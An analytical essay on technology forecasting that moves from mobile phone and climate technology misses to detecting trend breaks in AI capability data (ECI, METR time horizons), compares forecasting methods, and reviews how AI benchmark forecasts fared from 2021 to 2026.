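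Sheth and Sisodia describe how quickly the product changed. A handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s, and ten years later the cheapest cost less than $100. The average subscriber's monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70. Business customers bought 71% of phones in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business users. An estimate of 2% may have been reasonable for the product AT&T tested in Chicago, but the number of possible customers grew as the price fell.

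### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A forecaster might hope to avoid such errors by fitting a logistic curve to the first years of sales. Its formula is:

N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt))

Here N(t) is the number of users after *t* years, K is the ceiling, and *r* is the starting growth rate. A equals K/N(0) − 1, so the curve starts at N(0) users.

While N is far below the ceiling K, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to (K/A)·e^(rt). K/A is almost equal to N(0), whatever the value of K. The early data therefore show where the curve started and how fast it was growing, but give almost no information about K.

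The table compares two markets that both start with 100,000 users and at first double every year (*r* = 0.69). One has a ceiling of 20 million users and the other a ceiling of 200 million.

| Year | Users if the ceiling is 20 million (millions) | Users if the ceiling is 200 million (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
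| 5 | 2.77 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 67.8 |
| 15 | 19.9 | 188.5 |

After three years the two markets differ by 3%, less than the error in many sales figures. After ten years the larger is four times the size of the smaller. The forecaster also has to estimate *r*, which makes the problem worse. If the smaller market starts out growing by a factor of 2.04 a year instead of 2, the two curves stay within 5% of each other for the first five years, by which time the smaller market is 15% full.

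Waiting for growth to slow is safer, but it can still mislead. The number of US mobile phone subscribers doubled in 1986, from 340,000 to 680,000, which gives an *r* of 0.69. By 1992 growth had slowed to 32% a year, an *r* of 0.28. That is about 40% of the starting rate, so on a logistic curve the market would be 60% full. With about 13 million subscribers in late 1993, the ceiling would be no higher than about 22 million.

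Growth picked up again to 46% in 1993, and by 2008 there were nearly 266 million subscribers. The slowdown was real, but it did not mean the market was filling up. To estimate a ceiling, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the series, such as how many people would buy the product at a tenth of the price.

### Take-offs that came late or have not come

Forecasters made the opposite error in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. Some questions were about climate technology in 2024, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with the outcomes.

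One question was about the cost of green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, about twice the experts' median.

The error was far larger for direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Superforecasters expected the world's plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The plants captured 0.01 million. The forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high, about as far off as Porter's mobile phone forecast, which was too low. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on both questions.

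An industry this small is hard to forecast because a few projects can determine the total. A single plant capturing 0.3 million tonnes a year would have made the superforecasters' median almost exactly right, but a one-year delay in opening it would have left their forecast 32 times too high. The 2024 outcomes also don't show whether take-off is late or will never happen. The tournament has further questions on both technologies that resolve in 2030.

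Offshore wind has also disappointed forecasters. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* cut the agency's growth outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter in a single year, citing policy changes in important markets, supply bottlenecks and rising costs. These are problems for any technology that needs large sites, permits and years of construction. Solar panels are mass-produced, so manufacturers get many more chances to make them cheaper.

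Companies were also far too optimistic about self-driving cars. In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in commercial ride services in 2021. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched a small robotaxi service only in June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with a safety monitor in each car.

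By 2026 self-driving cars were in use, but on a much smaller scale than these companies had promised. Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Someone who predicted in 2016 that such a service would exist within ten years was right, but predictions that it would be common by 2021 were wrong. The companies' promises are weaker evidence about forecasters than the tournament is, because Ford and Tesla had reason to impress customers and investors.

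Mobile phones also arrived late, and forecasters then underestimated their adoption. AT&T gave US regulators a technical description of its cellular system in December 1971, but disputes over radio frequencies delayed the first commercial service until October 1983. A forecast made in 1971 could have been far too high for 1980 and still far too low for 2000.

### What a list of famous misses can support

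Most of these cases are well known because the errors were so large, which makes them a poor sample of technology forecasts. Forecasts that were too low are also easier to remember, because they are about successful products such as mobile phones, which nearly everyone now owns, while most people have never heard of the products that failed.

Suppose 20 of 200 forecasts are at least ten times too low and another 20 are at least ten times too high. If writers keep retelling 15 of the low ones and 3 of the high ones, readers will hear of 18 failures, 83% of them too low, even though errors this large were equally common in both directions.

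People also disagree about which error is typical. Sheth and Sisodia told the story of the 900,000 users as a rare case of people underestimating a new technology, so they evidently thought excessive optimism was the usual mistake.

Hoekstra's comparison avoids part of the selection problem because it covers 13 editions of the IEA's forecasts, including any that happened to do well. But people pay attention to it because solar power grew so fast, and a similar chart for offshore wind might look quite different. The editions are also not independent tests, since the IEA may have repeated the same mistaken assumption in each one.

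A fairer test sets the questions before anyone knows the answers and then scores all of them, as the tournament did. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including climate technology, weapons and AI. The same forecasters expected too much progress on two climate technologies and too little on AI, so they had no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate change.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had some advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The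 result is modest evidence for simple rules, since there were only 38 questions and few of them were about adoption.

The two rules, forecasting no change and extending the trend, can give very different answers for a technology that might take off. The IEA's flat lines in effect forecast no change in yearly solar additions, and extending the trend would have beaten them easily. For direct air capture, a forecast of almost no growth would have beaten both the superforecasters and the experts. A forecaster who departs from both rules should have a specific reason, such as a plant already under construction or a price that many more buyers will soon be able to afford.

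## Detecting a change of trend in AI capability data and adjusting for it

A forecaster first has to decide which trend to extend. In METR's original data, from 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that METR also saw signs of a faster pace in 2024, with a doubling time nearer four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table continues each pace for two years from the 27-hour time horizon that the best public models had reached by then.

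| Doubling time | Growth over two years | 27 hours becomes | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 290 hours | 7 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 1,730 hours | 43 |
| 3.6 months | About 100-fold | 2,740 hours | 69 |

Shortening the assumed doubling time from seven months to four changes the forecast from AI completing projects that take a skilled person seven weeks to AI completing projects that take most of a year. A forecaster therefore needs a way to tell whether the pace really changed, and to adjust for it if it did.

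### One line or two

Whether a series has accelerated depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the time horizon is 10 minutes, then 20, 40 and 80 in successive years. The yearly gains grow from 10 minutes to 40, but the doubling time stays at one year. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. The ECI is already on a suitable scale, so analysts can plot it directly.

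The analyst also has to choose which AI models to include. Most analyses keep only those that beat every earlier model when they came out, which leaves few data points. Epoch AI began one analysis of the ECI with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept 17.

Epoch AI fitted a single straight line to those 17 scores, then two lines that join at a break date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The best score rose by about 8 points per year before that date and 15 points per year after it.

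Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because an analyst can give both the same slope. The improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) makes this comparison:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the line, and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. A single line has two parameters, its level and its slope. Two joined lines have four: a level, two slopes and the break date.

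With 17 points, each extra parameter adds ln(17), or about 2.8, to the BIC, so the two extra parameters in the joined lines add 5.7. The joined lines reduced the squared errors by about two fifths, which lowers the first term of the BIC by about 9. The BIC was 47.0 for the joined lines and 50.4 for the single line. For someone who thought both equally likely beforehand, a difference of 3.4 gives odds of about e^(3.4/2), or between 5 and 6 to 1, in favour of a break.

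That is moderate evidence, and the true odds are probably lower. The formula treats the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates makes a bend more likely to appear by chance. Epoch AI's figures imply that a single straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation in the 17 scores, but a good fit does not rule out a break.

### How firm the date is

A real break should not depend on one or two models. To check this, Epoch AI drew models from its data at random, so that some appeared twice and others dropped out, then repeated the whole fit. In 2,000 such trials, the joined lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time.

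The trials gave a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date, and of 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace for the new one. The evidence that the ECI accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence about when it did so or by how much. Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. That is six months after the best estimate of the ECI's break date and just outside its 90% interval.

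The April date is also odd because it comes before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to these models, but OpenAI did not release the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024. The early date probably results from requiring the two lines to meet. If scores jump and then rise faster, joined lines cannot reproduce the jump, and they fit best with a bend placed too early.

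Later data support this explanation. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. The best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year, and the best non-reasoning models gained 6. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, before any reasoning model existed. On this reading, the ECI went through a discontinuity and a structural break at the same time.

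### Testing the curves on later data

BIC measures how well a curve fits data the analyst already has, but a forecaster cares more about how well the curve would have predicted later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used such predictions as its main test, applying it to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

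Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each data series. One was a single straight line, another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line with one break if that improved the BIC. The other five steepen continuously, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

The test uses an expanding window. For METR's series, Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and compared its predictions with all later data. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison, continuing to the end of the series. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the following six months as the main score.

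A company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that fills in a value for every day between releases. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days, changed which curve ranked first. The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. There was a jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

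The winning curve had the advantage of hindsight. Its slopes came only from earlier data at each step, but the people who split the models into these two groups already knew the later results. In September 2024, a forecaster would have had to guess that o1-preview was the start of a new group and not just one good model.

On each measure, several continuously steepening curves also did nearly as well as the winner. The two kinds of model lead to different forecasts, because a single break leads to a new steady pace, while a steepening curve implies that progress will keep getting faster. The September 2026 data favour a steady pace, at least on the ECI. Scores for reasoning models stayed close to a straight line until June. No model set a record between 9 June and 1 September, while the line rose by about 3 points.

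If each doubling of time horizon corresponds to roughly five ECI points, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling time of about 4.3 months. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 3.6 months is a little shorter, but the conversion is too rough to treat the difference as a second acceleration.

### How soon an acceleration becomes visible

These tests had at least a year of data from after the break, but a forecaster would like to detect a break much sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports simulations in which AI capability suddenly starts to improve twice as fast. The researchers generated artificial benchmark scores, estimated capability from them, fitted two joined lines to the estimates, and flagged an acceleration if the second line's slope was more than a chosen multiple of the first's.

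With a moderate amount of noise, the doubled pace was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and increasing it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models accelerated, as might happen if one company made a breakthrough and its rivals did not.

The drawback is false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration at all, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled its pace, and that the method never misses a real case. After an alarm, the chance is

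0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

The researchers therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. When they ran the method on real data, they found a break in April 2024 with a 1.95-fold speed-up. Their threshold was 2, so the alarm would not have gone off, even though later tests supported the acceleration.

Recognizing the change of trend took longer in practice than in the simulations. METR raised the possibility of a faster pace in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models appeared. It found stronger evidence with an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, and Epoch AI published its comparison of eight curves three months later.

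### Objections to the 2024 acceleration

Some critics reject the question of whether the trend changed, because a capability score has no natural unit. They accept that a score can rank models but not that it can measure the size of the gaps between them. If every ECI point gained after April 2024 represented about half as much improvement as an earlier one, the bend would disappear.

The ECI's scale depends on an assumption about how benchmark scores rise with capability. But the calculation doesn't use models' release dates, so nobody could have tuned the scale to produce a bend in 2024. A forecaster who has to predict the ECI itself needs only the published series. The assumption matters more when someone uses the bend to argue about something else, such as how soon AI will replace researchers.

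Time horizons do have a natural unit, but the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could create a false acceleration. That acceleration would have come too early to explain the measured one, because models were leaving the easy stretch just as the measured pace picked up. In the table of METR's original estimates that Epoch AI published, the best time horizon was 5 minutes in March 2023 and 30 minutes in October 2024.

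The doubling time fell from about eight months over the easy stretch to about four months over the following 13 months, whereas growth should have slowed at that point if capability had improved steadily. The four-month figure depends heavily on the last data point, Claude Opus 4.5. If the series ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier, the doubling time would be 5.3 months, still shorter than before.

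METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that METR timed only a few times or not at all. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

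If every time horizon is too high by the same factor c, its logarithm is too high by ln(c), which does not change the slope of the trend line. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have had stronger people attempt its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and recent growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

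This problem is more serious for recent figures than for the 2024 break, when time horizons were well under an hour. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Cotra also warned in March that the best model was close to exhausting those tasks.

The ECI and METR's series might also share a fault, which would make their agreement weak evidence of real improvement. Both depend heavily on problems with checkable answers, and developers have strong reasons to train models to do well on such tests. Scores on the two measures are closely related. The capability estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Either a real improvement or better preparation for tests would produce that agreement.

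Epoch AI built its WeirdML index with similar statistics and found no acceleration, which is weak evidence that the statistics alone do not create one. But WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

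The objection that I find hardest to answer concerns scope.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This suits them to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and which developers used much more heavily from 2024. Epoch AI says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

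Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Models could fall short of that standard and still be improving faster than before, but the result is a reason not to apply a doubling time measured on software tasks to office work in general.

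### The flattening hypothesis

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) saw the beginning of a plateau in the same time horizons. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve stopped steepening on 6 June 2025, when the best time horizon was about 100 minutes. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the implied ceiling was only a little over three hours.

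The S-curve fitted the 15 points much better than METR's exponential curve, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons. In minutes, a 10% error on a time horizon of 162 minutes adds roughly 1,000 times as much to the squared error as a 10% error on one of 5 minutes. The last few models therefore largely determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

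They also proposed a more detailed explanation, in which a model's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

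The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. In February 2026, the same month as the paper, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling the curve implied. Kinniment and colleagues' figures from November, which show time horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, are also strong evidence against the more detailed forecast.

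Growth may have slowed in the second half of 2026, but these estimates are weak evidence that it did. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean doubling only about every eight months. However, the two estimates come from different sets of tasks, and the first is very imprecise.

Ge and colleagues claimed only to have shown that a plateau was plausible. Their forecast failed, but they also prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, and this result still holds. If AI progress works like this, someone who extends the exponential trend is also predicting further breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

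### Adjusting a forecast after a suspected break

A forecaster who suspects a break can discard old data, correct the old trend by its latest error, extend only the most recent change, or average several forecasts. These methods all respond faster to a new trend than a line fitted to the whole record, but their forecasts are noisier or keep some error from the old trend.

Suppose it is 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, and the task is to forecast the best METR time horizon on 24 November, 222 days later. The calculations below use METR's original estimates for the ten record-setting models from GPT-2 to o3, as listed by Epoch AI. The estimate for o3 was 91 minutes.

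| Method | Doubling time | Forecast for 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all ten models | 6.4 months | 139 minutes |
| The same line, plus its latest error | 6.4 months | 201 minutes |
| Line through the last six models | 4.3 months | 255 minutes |
| Latest change only | 2.4 months | 760 minutes |
| Average of the ten-model and six-model lines | 5.1 months | 188 minutes |

**Shorter data windows.** A line fitted to only the last six models, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, is steeper because it leaves out the slower years, but its growth rate is less certain. The standard error of the growth rate, a measure of its typical error from chance, is 0.06 doublings a year with ten models and 0.28 with six. Halving the length of an evenly spaced record generally multiplies this error by about 2.8, because it leaves half as many points covering half the time.

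A forecast based on fewer models also depends more on each one. Removing o3 lowers the six-model forecast from 255 minutes to 187, but lowers the ten-model forecast only from 139 to 127. Using four models instead of six would raise the forecast from 255 minutes to 337.

**Adding back the latest error.** The ten-model line gave a time horizon of 63 minutes for the day o3 came out, and o3's actual horizon was 45% higher. In economics, adding such an error to later forecasts is called an intercept correction. On a logarithmic scale, adding the error means multiplying the forecast by 1.45, which raises it from 139 minutes to 201.

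This is the right correction after a discontinuity. After a change of slope, it helps at first, but later forecasts fall behind the new trend. If o3's high score was noise, the correction copies that noise into every later forecast. It also roughly doubles the variance of the forecast error, because the error now includes the noise in o3's estimate as well as the noise in the outcome.

**Forecasting from recent changes.** The time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 91 for o3 in only 51 days. Continuing that pace gives 760 minutes, or nearly 13 hours. The method adapts fastest of all, but it multiplies any error in the two estimates. If y is the logarithm of the time horizon, the forecast is

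y(o3) + (222 / 51) × [y(o3) − y(Claude 3.7 Sonnet)]

The two estimates therefore enter with weights of 5.4 and −4.4. If their errors are independent and equally large, the forecast has about seven times the noise of a single estimate. Measuring the change over a longer period reduces this noise. Using the 300 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, the same method gives a forecast of 295 minutes with only about twice the noise of one estimate, but it responds more slowly to any break within those 300 days.

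**Averaging.** The average in the table is a geometric mean, which weights the logarithms of the two forecasts equally. It reduces the worst errors of either line, but if the break is real, it keeps half of the old line's error. A forecaster can instead weight the lines by the evidence. Someone who thought a break was five times as likely as no break would give the six-model line five sixths of the weight and forecast 231 minutes.

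METR later estimated time horizons of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. The ten-model line was too low for both. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which contains every forecast in the table, so this one outcome cannot show which method is best. The expanding-window test can compare the methods more fairly because it repeats the forecasts from many starting dates.

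The choice of method matters less over seven months than over two years, because errors in the growth rate compound over time. The six-model line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, but with so few points the 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 6.0 months. Over two years, that interval implies growth of between 16-fold and about 140-fold, even if no further break occurs.

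## How forecasts of AI capability fared

The first people paid to forecast AI benchmark scores had almost no trend to extend. Later forecasters had several years of data, and in 2025 their median forecasts were mostly close. In 2026 progress again far outpaced some forecasts, especially in mathematics.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

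| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to mislead | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU scores were far into the upper tails of the contestants' distributions, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide those distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have prevented the miss in his MMLU forecast, but he was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH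 score without such a limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The best score on MATH in August 2021 was 6.9%, and contestants forecast that it would almost double, to 12.7%, by 30 June 2022. That forecast was not below trend, since researchers had tried so few models on the benchmark that there was little trend to extend. But contestants neglected the possibility of a jump. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers happened to publish on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the forecast would have been nearly double the actual record.

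The size of that one miss is therefore a poor measure of the contestants' skill. Their forecast for 2025 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a single day. They expected a MATH score of a little over 50% by then, which even Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and AI reached that score three years early. They also had some warning that such jumps happen. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

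The jump turned out to be a discontinuity rather than the start of a faster pace. The best MATH score rose 19 points to 69.6% by June 2023, after rising 43 points in the jump. Scores had less room to rise by then, but even in log-odds, which adjust for that, the second gain was only about a third of the first. Someone who took the jump for a new trend would have forecast about 93% for June 2023.

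*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared more forecasters on the 2023 outcomes. Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The MATH score fell within the range that Hypermind's contestants forecast, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. When Steinhardt made his forecast, their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although he calculated that combining two published techniques would already give 74.2%. Their forecast was therefore below trend, since it allowed for no new advances over a whole year.

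*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this ranking, with Metaculus and Steinhardt best and Hypermind worst, and recommends using such records to decide whose longer-range forecasts to give more weight. But the second-year ranking depends on two benchmarks that tend to rise together. A record this short can show little more than that a group was too cautious about language models in 2022.

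### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had more participants, and its AI questions ran longer. The Forecasting Research Institute later looked up the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
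| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This reflects worse on the superforecasters if the four outcomes were independent than if they were closely linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four is the product of the probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, and the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If one advance in language models was bound to produce all four, the chance of all four is the smallest probability in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the results favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The second ratio is probably closer to the truth, because much the same technology produced all four results.

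The superforecasters erred partly because they were slow to recognise recent progress. The tournament had two rounds of forecasts, centred on July and October 2022. In the first, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Some may have missed the news, and others may have run out of time. They had raised their forecasts by the second round, so the delay lasted only a few months.

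The superforecasters' revised forecasts still gave rapid progress too little probability, as did the experts' forecasts to a lesser extent. Steinhardt compared both with the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, which drew on almost a year of extra data. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four would have been around 5% if the original ranges had been sound.

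Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Whether the rule would have beaten them on AI depends on the question and, for MATH, also on the month in which the rule was applied. Before Minerva, the rule would have predicted a score not far above 7%. After Minerva, it would have predicted a score near 100% for 2024. The outcome was above the experts' median of 80%, so the later forecast would have missed by less than 20 points, although the rule had been far too high a year earlier.

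Trend extrapolation would have failed to predict an AI gold medal at the Olympiad, because no AI had won one before and extending that record gives a forecast of no medal. A forecaster could instead have extrapolated scores on an easier mathematics test, but would have had to judge what score on that test corresponds to a gold medal. Extrapolation probably would have helped to forecast benchmark scores once they had begun to change, but not the first occurrence of an event.

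The experts were more accurate on AI, but across the whole tournament the two groups were almost equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was also unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk, so giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight, as the 2026 review suggests, would have made little difference to the tournament's long-range forecasts.

### The 2025 survey

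By the end of 2024, forecasters had more data and had seen several surprises. The organisation AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would do in 2025. It recruited most of the 421 participants through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030.

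Epoch AI published an analysis of the results with AI Digest. The last column below shows the median forecaster's expected gain divided by the actual gain. Where scores changed after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, both gains are measured from the later scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
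| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave. Some forecasters predicted a below-trend score and wrote only that the benchmark was hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at these tasks might look dangerous. This second group may have predicted the models' capabilities correctly but misjudged what companies would publish.

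Scores on SWE-Bench Verified stopped at about 81%, lower than forecasters predicted. Many had expected a score close to the maximum, which seemed sensible because benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores stopped short.

This is a good record, but it doesn't show that forecasters foresaw a break. The most abrupt change, o3's jump on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, came while the survey was open. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the jump, so most forecasters only had to judge how fast scores would rise from the new level. Ajeya Cotra, who answered a week before it, overestimated nearly every other benchmark but not FrontierMath.

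People who expected a larger acceleration did no better. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, had three named staff members in the top 41. Two of them were hurt most by overestimating progress on RE-Bench, and the third by overestimating progress on SWE-Bench Verified. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had seen fairly good arguments for a leap in 2025, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and a model with an estimated time horizon above eight hours appeared six months later. He estimated the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the long run, so progress was faster but there was no leap.

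Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Many forecasters doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and seem to have been right, but they underestimated how much a model could help a beginner with a known one. The larger error was on revenue, which grew about twice as much as the median forecaster expected.

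### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra came third in that survey. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year.

Her starting point was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours. Anthropic had released it on 24 November 2025, which left 13.2 months until the end of 2026. If time horizons double every *d* months, the forecast is

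4.82 × 2^(13.2/*d*)

The table gives the result for several trends, and the doubling times that Cotra's own figures imply.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 20th percentile | 8.1 months | 15 hours |
| Long-run trend | 7 months | 18 hours |
| Cotra's median | 5.7 months | 24 hours |
| METR's January 2026 estimate of the pace since 2023 | 4.3 months | 40 hours |
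| Cotra's 80th percentile | 4.3 months | 40 hours |
| Faster recent trend | 4 months | 48 hours |

Cotra's median of 24 hours was not far above the long-run trend's 18 hours. It matches a weighted average, on a log scale, of those 18 hours and the fast trend's 48, with 70% of the weight on the long-run trend. Someone who accepted Epoch AI's statistical odds of at least 5 to 1 that the ECI had accelerated, and applied them to time horizons, would have put at least 83% of the weight on the fast trend and forecast about 40 hours or more.

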